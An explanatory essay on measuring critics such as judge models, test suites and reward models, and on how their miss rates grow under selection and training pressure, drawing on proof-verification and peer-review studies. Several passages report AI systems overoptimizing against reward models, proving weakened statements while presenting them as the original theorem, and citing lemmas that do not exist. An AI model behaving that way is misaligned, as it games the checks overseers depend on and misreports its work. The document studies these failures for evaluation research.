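# How much surviving a fixed critic is worth when generators optimize against it

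## What surviving a critic can show

A critic is anything that checks a piece of work and passes it, rejects it or scores it. Test suites check programs, referees check papers, and judge models, which are language models instructed to grade, can check almost any text. People rely on critics because checking everything themselves would take too long, and work that has passed a critic usually deserves more trust than work that has not. How much more depends on how often the critic lets errors through and how hard someone searched for work that would pass. A long enough search can find flawed work that the critic passes, and the critic's verdict alone doesn't distinguish it from good work.

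This problem arises in several fields. Statisticians worry about researchers who run many tests and publish the one that came out well. Economists cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its link to the goal once people use it as a target. The problem has become practical in machine learning because models now produce proofs, programs and arguments much faster than experts can read them.

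### A proof that a judge model passed

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the agent generates, verifies and revises proofs in natural language. Its verifier is a judge model.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 were valid proofs of a misread or badly stated problem, often a trivial one. Among the 200, an answer that had passed the verifier therefore had a little under a one in three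 chance of being a technically correct proof.

Other judge models have done better on other material. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asks provers to prove theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science. One of its authors reviewed ten proofs by GPT-5.5 that the verifier had accepted, and found all ten correct. Ten is a small sample, though. If a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no errors about one time in eighteen. Theorems that have already been proved are also an easier test than open problems.

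Some recent results avoid the judge model. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, each with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This check settles whether the steps follow, but an expert must still decide whether the formal statement is the intended one, as Feng and colleagues point out. Their 50 valid but pointless proofs show how often that can go wrong.

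### Terms, and the standard behind them

The *generator* is the model, person or team that produces candidate outputs. A *fixed critic* does not change while the generator searches, revises or trains against it. The *base rate*, p, is the share of the generator's outputs that are correct before any checking. The *true acceptance rate*, t, is the probability that the critic passes a correct output. The *miss rate*, f (often called the false positive rate in the literature), is the probability that it passes a wrong one.

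All three assume a trusted judgment of what is correct, called the *gold standard*. For proofs in prose, this usually comes from human experts, who also disagree a little. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a judge model receives the problem and the candidate proof, sometimes with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and returns a grade from 0 to 7. They built 48 candidate solutions by planting errors in correct ones and had two experts grade them independently. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models in the study matched this agreement.

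The gold standard also has to specify which question the output must answer. Among Aletheia's graded passes, 31.5% were technically correct, but only 6.5% were correct under the intended meaning of the problems. *QED* (2026), which presents a multi-agent system for proving open problems, reports that its generator produced the same gap. The system's models sometimes changed a quantifier, strengthened an assumption or proved a special case, and presented the result as the original theorem. Even a careful judge will pass nearly all of these if it checks only whether each step follows.

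### What one pass is worth

Take the simplest case. The generator writes one proof without regard to the critic, and the critic reads it once. The proof is correct and passes with probability pt; it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. By Bayes' rule the chance that a passed proof is correct, called the *precision of a pass*, is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Of 1,000 proofs, 200 are correct, and 180 of those pass. The other 800 are wrong, and 80 of those pass. So 180 of the 260 proofs that pass are correct, or 69%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same fraction as the ceiling on accuracy for a system that submits a random accepted candidate.

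Odds make the arithmetic easier. Before checking, the odds that the proof is correct are 1 to 4. A pass multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, t / f, which here is 9. The new odds are 9 to 4, which is again 69%.

A real judge can come close to these numbers under good conditions. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) ran cheap judge models on 1,000 human-graded Olympiad proofs and gave the judges a correct solution for comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 81.2% of the proofs the humans had passed, and the humans agreed with 81.5% of its passes. Since 34% of the proofs were good by the human grade, f is about 0.095 and t / f is about 8.5. Grayzel does not claim that this carries over to judging without a reference solution, as anyone checking a new proof must.

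The base rate matters as much as the critic. With a likelihood ratio of 9, an output that passes has a 90% chance of being correct if half of the generator's outputs are correct, 32% if one in twenty is, and 8% if one in a hundred is. The same critic can therefore be quite reliable on homework but wrong in most of its passes on open problems, where fewer outputs are correct.

Precision alone therefore does not show how good a critic was. For Aletheia, we can at least set an upper limit. If the verifier had only wrong answers to reject on the 488 problems where nothing passed, then it passed all 63 correct answers and 137 of 625 wrong ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 4.6. Any correct answer it rejected would lower that figure. The figure also reflects more than a single check of each answer, because Aletheia revises its proofs, and some of the 212 had presumably been through rounds of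 correction before they passed.

### Severe tests

Philosophers of science reached a similar conclusion. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Karl Popper (1957) recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain any case, including both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child. In the notation above, t and f are both 1, so no number of confirmations provides evidence for the theory.

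Popper's contrasting example was Arthur Eddington's 1919 eclipse expedition, which measured whether the sun bends starlight as Einstein had predicted. A finding of no bending would have refuted the theory. Popper argued that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory if one looks for them, and that they should count only when they come from a serious attempt at refutation.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo turned this into a requirement about probabilities. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) writes that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and, with high probability, would not have passed so well had it been false. Mayo (2024) states more broadly, in seminar slides, that there is no evidence for a claim if little or nothing has been done that would have found it flawed. For critics, this means that a pass is evidence that an output is right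 only to the extent that a wrong output would probably have failed.

Mayo would not accept the likelihood ratio as a summary of this, however, because severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, which differs from how probable the claim is. A critic with t = 0.9 and f = 0.01 is a severe test by most standards, yet if only one output in a thousand is correct, an output that passes has only about an 8% chance of being correct, so anyone deciding what to believe also needs the base rate.

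Mayo's other reason concerns search. A standard statistical likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses, and it is the same whether the researcher fixed the hypothesis in advance or picked it afterwards to fit the data. She calls such after-the-fact choices "biasing selection effects". Her opponents, including van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, accept this insensitivity as a consequence of their principle of evidence. The dispute is easier to settle for critics than for statistics in general, because t and f are already error rates of a procedure. If the evidence is "this output reached me with a pass", the relevant probabilities must cover the whole process that led to it, including discarded attempts, so a ratio measured on single, unselected outputs is wrong for an output that took a hundred tries.

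### Four kinds of selection pressure

*Selection pressure* is how hard someone chose or shaped the outputs to satisfy the critic. There are four common ways to apply it.

- More attempts: the generator keeps producing candidates until one passes, and the failures disappear. At f = 0.1, a generator that has nothing but wrong proofs gets one through about every ten tries.
- Choice by score: the critic grades n candidates and the user keeps the best, a procedure known as best-of-n. The winner tends to owe part of its score to error in its favour, which statisticians call the winner's curse.
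- Revision under feedback: the critic's objections go back to the generator, which changes the same output until the objections stop. Each verdict or comment carries some information about what the critic will accept, so one can measure the pressure in bits.
- Training: the critic's scores change the generator itself, and every later output leans towards what scored well. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which gives in nats (a unit of information, like the bit) how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original one.

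*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) treats resistance to such pressure as a separate requirement for a verifier, alongside accuracy and low resource use. It claims that human raters, reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) and judge models all fail this requirement under enough pressure, but the measurement it cites covers only reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against small reward models, using a larger reward model in place of human judgment.

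A critic can fail through different mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. Some of the everyday examples below come from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019).

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets a decent team, though a worse one than their height suggested.
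- Extremal: selection reaches values so extreme that the familiar relation between measure and goal breaks down. A wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather reads too low in a storm beyond its design limit.
- Causal: someone raises the measure by a route that does not pass through the goal. Umbrellas and rain go together, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- Adversarial: another agent with aims of its own learns about the measure and manipulates it. In a story from colonial India, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

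Regressional and extremal effects need only selection, so making more attempts and choosing by score is enough to produce them. Regressional effects appear from the start, and extremal ones appear when the number of candidates grows large. Causal effects need an intervention, such as revision under feedback. A writer who deletes the sentence that a referee questioned has removed the objection but may have left the flaw in the argument. Training combines selection with intervention and can produce any of the four effects. Adversarial effects are most likely where the generator can model its critic. A trained model may learn to do this, and an author who knows the referees already can. These boundaries are not strict, since Demski and Garrabrant note that a rich enough search space contains adversarial outputs even if nobody put them there, so a very large blind search could find one.

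The mechanisms also differ in how much damage they do. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, expected quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly than the score. A high score with this kind of regressional error should therefore be adjusted downward. In their experiments, true quality eventually fell as optimization continued, which they attributed mainly to extremal effects. They expected no adversarial effects from the GPT-3-class models they used, and warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of them.

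### When the ratio reaches 1

Each kind of pressure can raise the miss rate on the outputs that people receive, even though the critic has not changed. The table holds t at 0.9 and shows the precision of a pass as f rises, for three base rates.

| Miss rate f | t / f | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 32% | 69% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 14% | 43% | 75% |
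| 0.5 | 1.8 | 9% | 31% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the critic passes wrong outputs as often as correct ones, so an output that passes is no more likely to be correct than the base rate, p. The outputs may still be good, because training against the critic may have improved the generator and raised p. The ratio t / f can also drop below 1 if the pressure favours errors that the critic passes more often than correct work, and a pass is then evidence against the output. Anyone relying on a pass from a fixed critic therefore needs to know how much pressure it takes for t / f, measured on the optimized outputs, to fall to 1.

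## Measuring how often the critic lets errors through

To measure how selection pressure affects a critic, one first needs t and f for unselected outputs. These are straightforward to estimate where a gold standard exists, such as an answer key, a fuller test suite or a panel of experts. One uses it to label a sample of outputs, then calculates t and f from the counts.

### From labelled outputs to precision

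The sample should come from the generator in question, on problems like those it will face in use, and include both outputs the critic passes and outputs it rejects. Graders label each output correct or wrong, preferably without seeing the critic's verdict. The share of correct outputs that passed estimates t, and the share of wrong outputs that passed estimates f.

Suppose experts label 200 proofs and find 60 correct and 140 wrong. If the critic passed 54 of the correct proofs and 14 of the wrong ones, t is about 0.90 and f about 0.10. The 95% intervals, by Wilson's method, run from 0.80 to 0.95 for t and from 0.06 to 0.16 for f. The likelihood ratio is about 9, but it could be as low as 5 or as high as 16 if t and f are at opposite ends of their intervals. In this sample, 54 of the 68 passed proofs were correct, or 79%. At a base rate of one in twenty, the share of passed proofs that are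 correct was given earlier as 32%, but the uncertainty in t and f means it could be anywhere from 21% to 45%.

Most of that spread comes from f, and small miss rates take many labels to estimate precisely. If a critic passes none of n wrong outputs, the 95% upper limit on f is about 3/n, so showing that f is below 1% takes about 300 wrong outputs with no misses.

Estimating t and f requires expert labels on rejected outputs as well as on passes. Labeling only the passes saves expert time, but it gives only the precision of a pass on this material. Suppose a critic passes 100 of 1,000 outputs, and experts find 30 of the 100 wrong. They then label a random 90 of the 900 rejected outputs and find 9 correct. Scaled up by ten, the rejected outputs include about 90 correct ones and 810 wrong ones. So f is 30/840, or 3.6%, even though 30% of the passes were wrong, and t is only 70/160, or 44%. This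 critic misses few errors but rejects more than half of the correct outputs.

Real intervals are wider than these formulas suggest for two reasons. The first is that outputs on the same problem are not independent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train language models. In one of those studies, a checker's failures on eight answers to the same problem had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, meaning that about half of the variation in failures came from differences between problems. At that correlation, 800 labelled answers to 100 problems carry about as much information as 170 independent ones.

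Labeling errors can also distort the measured miss rate. Suppose a critic with t = 0.9 and f = 0.02 judges 500 correct and 500 wrong outputs. If the graders mistakenly mark 25 of the correct outputs as wrong, the critic will pass about 22 of those 25, along with 10 of the outputs that really are wrong. Its measured miss rate is then 32/525, or about 6%, three times the true value. Something like this happened with MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original MBPP tests accept 15.3% of a base model's programs that a larger test suite rejects, but inspection showed that only about half of those accepted programs were really wrong, so using the hand-checked labels would roughly halve the miss rate.

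### Why the miss rate belongs to a pair

A critic's miss rate is an average over the generator's mistakes. Because generators make different mistakes, the rate is not a fixed property of the critic, though people often speak of it as one.

A hypothetical judge model passes 5% of proofs with an algebra slip and 60% of proofs with a subtle gap. If 90% of a weak generator's wrong proofs contain slips and 10% contain gaps, the fraction of wrong proofs that pass, f, is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.1. A stronger generator has learned to make fewer slips, so its wrong proofs are 20% slips and 80% gaps, and f for the same judge rises to 0.49.

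The stronger generator also gets more proofs right. If the weak one has a base rate of 0.2 and the strong one 0.6, and t is 0.9 for both, a proof that passes is 68% likely to be correct if it came from the weak generator and 73% likely if it came from the strong one. Passing the critic therefore raises the probability that a proof is correct by 48 points for the weak generator, but by only 13 points for the strong one.

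Iyengar measured the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with a few basic tests each. These tests were the critic, and HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests for the same problems, was the gold standard. Across 17 models, the miss rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small and weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The models ranked almost the same by accuracy as by miss rate (rank correlation 0.97). The pattern held for ten models on MBPP and three on harder contest problems. Stroebl and colleagues had reported this pattern in 2024.

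A program that passes the larger set of tests will nearly always pass the basic ones too, so t is close to 1. The likelihood ratio of a pass therefore falls from about 67 for Vicuna-7B to about 3 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's higher miss rate may not mean that its mistakes are subtler, because it fails on few problems and those may happen to be the ones with poor tests. Under either explanation, the miss rate on its wrong programs is 31%, so a pass is the same evidence that a GPT-4o program is correct.

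*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of judge models, dealt with this objection more directly. It used 15 language models both as generators and as verifiers. The verifiers saw a problem and a worked solution, without the right answer, and reasoned their way to a verdict of correct or incorrect. The researchers scored these verdicts using the known final answer. To compare generators fairly, they measured error detection only on problems where every generator had produced at least one wrong answer. One verifier's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator got stronger, a result Gupta and Joshi cite.

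On mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. So f, the share of wrong answers that pass, rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Since t, the share of correct answers that pass, cannot exceed 1, a pass from this verifier multiplies the odds that a Qwen3-32B answer is correct by at most 1.2. Zhou and colleagues chose a striking example, and the verifier is an old model by now. But the drop appeared for nearly every verifier they tried, in mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning, and it persisted when they used a much larger verifier.

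Their explanation matches the example of the imaginary judge above. A weak generator tends to contradict itself or make other surface errors. When a strong generator makes a mistake, such as missing a case early on, the rest of the solution follows consistently from it and reads well. A separate judge model that looked for surface errors found fewer of them as the generators improved.

Problem difficulty had a different effect, mostly on t. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that the verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The verifiers tended to solve each problem themselves and compare answers, so they rejected correct answers when their own solution was wrong. A sample of easy problems will therefore overstate both t and the base rate for hard ones.

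Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier four correct and four wrong answers to each problem where they could. This estimates t and f efficiently, because each rate depends on only one kind of answer. Precision has to come from the formula, with the generator's real base rate, rather than from the sample, because the researchers fixed the sample's base rate at one half.

As a result, a weaker generator with a critic can nearly catch up with a stronger one. When GPT-4o, as the verifier, filtered both models' answers to fairly easy problems, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5.

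### When resetting the threshold is enough

Some critics return a score, and the user sets the passing threshold. Iyengar compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1 under 19 reward models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With one threshold for both generators, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened under only 9 of the 19, about what would be expected by chance.

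So these reward models still separated the larger model's right answers from its wrong ones about as well as before. They gave higher scores to all of its answers, so more of the wrong ones passed the old threshold. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no threshold to adjust, and neither does a judge that returns only a verdict.

The comparison covers two generators from one family and counts only which had the higher miss rate, so it can't rule out small differences. Resetting the threshold also requires labelled correct answers from the new generator, so the user has to run a new measurement anyway. Iyengar concludes that users should measure the verifier again whenever the generator changes. Gupta and Joshi similarly recommend reporting both error rates, with an interval, on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of training.

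### Error rates of common critics

Different kinds of critic tend to err in different directions. Rule-based checkers, which compare a final answer with a known one, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics these checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 but an average t between 0.86 and 0.93. On general science questions, t drops to between 0.35 and 0.58. The acceptance rate also depends heavily on the settings, with four configurations of widely used checkers accepting between 54% and 95% of a set of rewritten answers that were all mathematically identical to the reference.

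Test suites, by contrast, err towards accepting bad programs, because they pass any program whose faults they don't trigger. Judge models mostly lean towards acceptance too. The table converts some measured rates into likelihood ratios.

| Critic | Outputs | t | f | t / f | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 answers | 0.90 | 0 in the sample | no finite estimate | Gupta and Joshi |
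| Judge model | MATH-500 answers | 0.84 | 0.34 | 2.5 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Eight judge models, average | Llama-3.1-70B on MATH-500 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 1.8 | Iyengar |
| AceMath-7B reward model | Answers with artificial errors | 0.61 | 0.02 | 30 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Basic HumanEval tests | Vicuna-7B programs | about 1 | 0.015 | 67 | Iyengar |
| Basic HumanEval tests | GPT-4o programs | about 1 | 0.31 | 3.2 | Iyengar |
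| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | Qwen3-32B on mathematics | at most 1 | 0.83 | at most 1.2 | Zhou and colleagues |

The outputs differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. The reward model's low miss rate comes from answers that researchers corrupted on purpose, and a generator's natural mistakes may be harder to spot. The rule-based checker has the best record, but it needs the right answer in advance, so it cannot check a new result.

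A formal proof checker needs no answer key, but it can pass a valid proof of the wrong statement, so someone still has to measure its miss rate against the intended meaning. Gupta and Joshi mention a system with 84.5% precision that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them.

### Two records of expert grading

For research mathematics, the gold standard is usually a specialist's reading, and few groups have collected enough readings to measure a verifier against them. Two groups that published their counts got very different results.

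In the Aletheia study, Feng and colleagues found that 63 of 200 graded answers that had passed the critic were technically correct, and 13 of those 63 were also correct under the intended meaning. If we treat these 200 as a sample of what the system would produce on similar problems, the 95% interval for the share of passing answers that are correct is 25% to 38% for technical correctness and 4% to 11% for the intended meaning.

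The labels behind these counts vary in quality. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant area, first reviewed the passes quickly, accepting some noise, and narrowed them to 27 candidates. Specialists then examined those closely. Even careful readers sometimes disagreed. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth thought the phrase "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply" covered too large a step, and discussion did not settle the matter.

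Aletheia misread some of the problems because nobody had given it the conventions explained on the database's website. It often picked a different valid meaning for a technical term. Better instructions might have raised the share of meaningful answers without any change to the verifier.

Dividing the 13 by the 700 problems the agent attempted also wouldn't give a success rate for proving open problems, because only four of the 13 seemed new, and two of those solved only part of a problem. In five of the other cases the agent had found an existing solution in the literature, and in four it had rediscovered one. The count of new results was nine until the team and outside experts searched the literature more thoroughly.

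The other record comes from *QED*, whose system wrote 214 candidate proofs for 18 research projects, with GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier. The verifier accepted 17 of them, and specialists in each area upheld all 17. If the verifier had only matched Aletheia's precision of 31.5%, the chance of all 17 being correct would have been about three in a billion, so luck does not explain the difference between the two systems.

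Still, 17 is a small number. If a share q of the verifier's passes were wrong, a run of 17 correct ones would have probability (1 − q)^17. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

So the record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a verifier that is wrong about one in six of the proofs it passes. This limit assumes independent proofs, but these were not quite independent, because some projects contained several related problems and the system revised failed proofs and tried again. In the extreme case where the 17 proofs came from only five projects (the number the system solved) and the proofs within each project were either all right or all wrong, the limit would be 45%.

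*QED* reports a false positive rate of 0 out of 17. This report calls that the false share among passes, which is one minus the precision. The miss rate is a share of the wrong proofs, and up to 197 of the rejected candidates could be wrong. The paper gives no expert grades for the rejected proofs, so the number of wrong proofs is unknown, and so is t. Even if all 197 were wrong, f could still be as high as 1.5%.

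Several differences could explain why the QED verifier's passes held up and most of Aletheia's did not. The QED verifier was much stricter, accepting 8% of candidate proofs, whereas Aletheia returned answers labeled potentially correct for 30% of its problems. Feng and colleagues used Aletheia's verifier to reduce 700 problems to a number a small team could read, so a lenient screen was reasonable. QED's verifier also compares the statement a proof establishes with the original problem, word by word, before it examines the argument. The people who judged QED's proofs had proposed the problems themselves, so the wording and intended meaning were probably clearer.

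The models and problems also differed. Without grades for the rejected outputs, we can't tell how much of the gap in precision comes from the base rate and how much from the critics. Each record supports conclusions only about passes from that particular system on similar problems.

### Where the errors sit

If f depends on the mix of mistakes, it helps to know what mistakes current systems make in research proofs. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten solved but unpublished problems in May and June 2026. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 resulting solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written which. The editors rated five solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to twelve and major revisions to three, and rejected nineteen.

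If the first two grades count as correct, the base rate was 17 in 39, or 44%. It ranged across systems from one solution in ten to six in nine on nearly the same problems, so it has to come from the same generator as the miss rate.

The referees repeatedly noticed that the solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but the hardest step only briefly. Some solutions simply stated that the key claim followed from "standard arguments". One solution to a problem about matroids was clear except at the crucial step, which was a vague paragraph citing important works irrelevant to the claim.

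The other weakness was in citations. On a metric geometry problem by Larry Guth, one system deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem that was essentially equivalent to the problem, which it attributed to an earlier paper of Guth's. That paper contains no such theorem. On a probability problem, two systems based their proofs on a pair of lemmas that do not appear in the sources they cited. Referees found a counterexample to one of these lemmas in the first solution, and noted that even a weaker form of its counterpart in the second would imply a conjecture that is still open.

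The errors could also involve very little text. A solution to a problem about random differential equations cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere. That distinction was the whole difficulty of the problem, and the editors said a non-expert would have trouble isolating the mistake.

A judge that reads a proof line by line has trouble catching errors like these, because most of the lines are fine and the faulty one may look like an ordinary appeal to known results. To check it, the judge has to open the cited paper or try to prove the claim. *QED* reports the same habits in its own trials and describes a verifier designed in response. The verifier looks up every cited theorem at its source, and the prover must mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full. In tests on two problems without the marking rule, the prover worked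 out the easier half of the argument and only sketched the harder half.

This is a reason to record the type of each error as well as its presence. A sample full of algebra slips will make a judge look better than it is at finding invented lemmas. Separate miss rates for each type also allow a rough forecast of f for a new generator. The imaginary judge from earlier passed 5% of slips and 60% of gaps, so for a generator whose wrong proofs are half slips and half gaps, f should be about 0.33. The forecast holds only if the new generator's gaps are no harder to spot than the old one's, which one can check by labeling a few of its proofs.

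## Measuring the critic when there is no answer key

Often nobody can label philosophical arguments as correct or wrong, because nobody knows which are which. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual when nobody has realistic access to the true answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is an example. A critic can pass or reject an argument about free will like any other output, and the formula for precision still holds if p is the share of arguments that are sound. But nobody can simply count the unsound arguments that passed, so we have to estimate f another way.

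### Why missed errors stay out of sight

A reader who has never found a flaw in the arguments a critic passed has only weak evidence that the critic is reliable if the flaws it misses are ones the reader would probably miss too. Suppose ten passed arguments each contain a subtle flaw, and the reader has a 2% chance of noticing each one. The chance of noticing none of them is 0.98^10, or 82%, compared with 100% if all ten arguments were sound. Finding no flaws is therefore only 1.2 times as likely with sound arguments as with flawed ones. Some misses show up when the critic passes two arguments with contradictory conclusions, but a consistent critic can still miss many flaws.

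A common reply is that flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm. A security hole may take months to find, but a programmer can often confirm it in minutes once someone describes it. This is a good reason to ask a second critic, but easy confirmation only helps with flaws that some critic finds. Flaws are also harder to confirm in philosophy, where people often disagree about whether an objection succeeds.

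The errors that survive checking also tend to be hard to detect. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted seven kinds of errors into simulated collections of measurements from scientific papers. Their combined checks caught 81% of the errors, and most of the rest were kinds that produce plausible values.

### Planting known flaws

One way to estimate f and t is to take arguments that experts accept as sound, break one step in a copy of each, and show the critic both versions. The share of broken copies that the critic passes is an estimate of f, and the share of originals it passes is an estimate of t. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the ones the generator produces naturally.

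Most tests of this kind use scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for current models, so Litvak made subtler errors, partly by deleting text. The best of eleven systems then caught 71 and the worst 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, and the best systems caught 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning.

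A weakness with citations doesn't show up in those averages. In the astrophysics papers, one system caught 47% of the errors about cited work, and no other caught more than 27%. The system that caught 47% was the only one that always had to retrieve and read the cited papers.

The user also has to decide before the test how a list of possible errors becomes a pass or a fail. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a test with 713 planted errors that each undermine a key claim of a paper, the best model included the planted error in its top ten candidates 39% of the time. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers. If every comment counted as a rejection, no paper would pass, sound or not. The user could instead pass any paper for which the critic labels no objection fatal.

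Hardware designs can be used to check whether planted flaws resemble natural ones, because a simulation can show whether a design works. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 language models faulty versions of the same 42 designs, some with planted bugs and some with real ones, mostly from code that other language models had written. The reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 real ones, so f was about three times as high for the real bugs. Mahmud suggests that real bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, whereas a planted bug changes one visible symbol. A flawed philosophical argument by a fluent writer is probably more like the real bugs, though nobody has measured this ratio for philosophy.

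The choice of sound arguments can also distort t. An argument about the climate that cites a climatologist uses the same form of reasoning as one that cites a talk-show host, but only the second is a fallacy. A critic that has learned to reject appeals to authority will reject both. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, found that standard test sets contain very few sound arguments that share the form of a fallacy. Their classifier wrongly flagged 16.6% of the sound texts in one standard set (t = 0.83), but 58.9% of new sound arguments that shared a fallacy's form (t = 0.41). A fair test of a philosophical critic needs a sound argument of the same form for each planted flaw.

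Weighting might correct for planted flaws that come in the wrong proportions. In a scheme Litvak considers, if systems catch only a tenth of the planted errors of some type, each error of that type they find in real papers counts as ten. This fails for types that no system catches, because there is nothing to multiply. Seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. A philosophical argument can also be flawed by omission, if it leaves out a rival explanation or a premise it depends on.

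### Testing on arguments that people later refuted

Refuted arguments contain natural mistakes, so they avoid the main problem with planted mistakes. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of the errors. Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 90%. With only 29 errors, the 95% interval for the tool's miss rate runs from about 4% to 26%.

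This method assumes that errors people have found are as hard to spot as errors they haven't, which is unlikely because people tend to find the easy ones first. The errors came from SPOT, a benchmark introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025). It includes only errors that authors or retraction notices have confirmed, and the same papers may contain others that nobody has recorded. A critic probably misses a larger share of the errors that remain in the literature than of the errors in such a sample.

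Refuted papers also give no estimate of t. Jayaram and colleagues offered an earlier version of the tool to authors preparing submissions to a theoretical computer science conference, and 56% of survey respondents called its feedback mostly or entirely factual. So a tool with a low miss rate may still raise many false objections, and rejecting every paper it objects to would then make t low as well.

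Another problem with famous philosophical refutations is that they are in language models' training data. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying back what one owes, and Socrates asks whether one should return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad. A model that produces this objection may be repeating it from its training data. Zubeldia and colleagues avoided this problem in their test by choosing preprints that appeared after the models' training data ended. In philosophy, this approach would leave very few cases, because clear refutations are rare and most are old.

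### Comparing the critic with expert ratings

Cooper and colleagues start from the claim that people can judge a philosophical argument more easily than its conclusion. They collected short position texts and critiques of them, and experts rated how successful each critique is. The critiques are therefore the outputs to be judged, and the critic is a model that rates them.

One position is an attempt to derive an "ought" from plain facts. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only about what someone believes, and three experts rated the critique between 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in the claim that all her beliefs are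 true, and the experts rated that one at least 0.95. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. The experts could agree about both critiques without settling whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is".

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The research group Epoch AI describes a model's score as the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average rating, multiplied by 100. Expert ratings contain some noise, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85. In August 2026, the best models were well below that.

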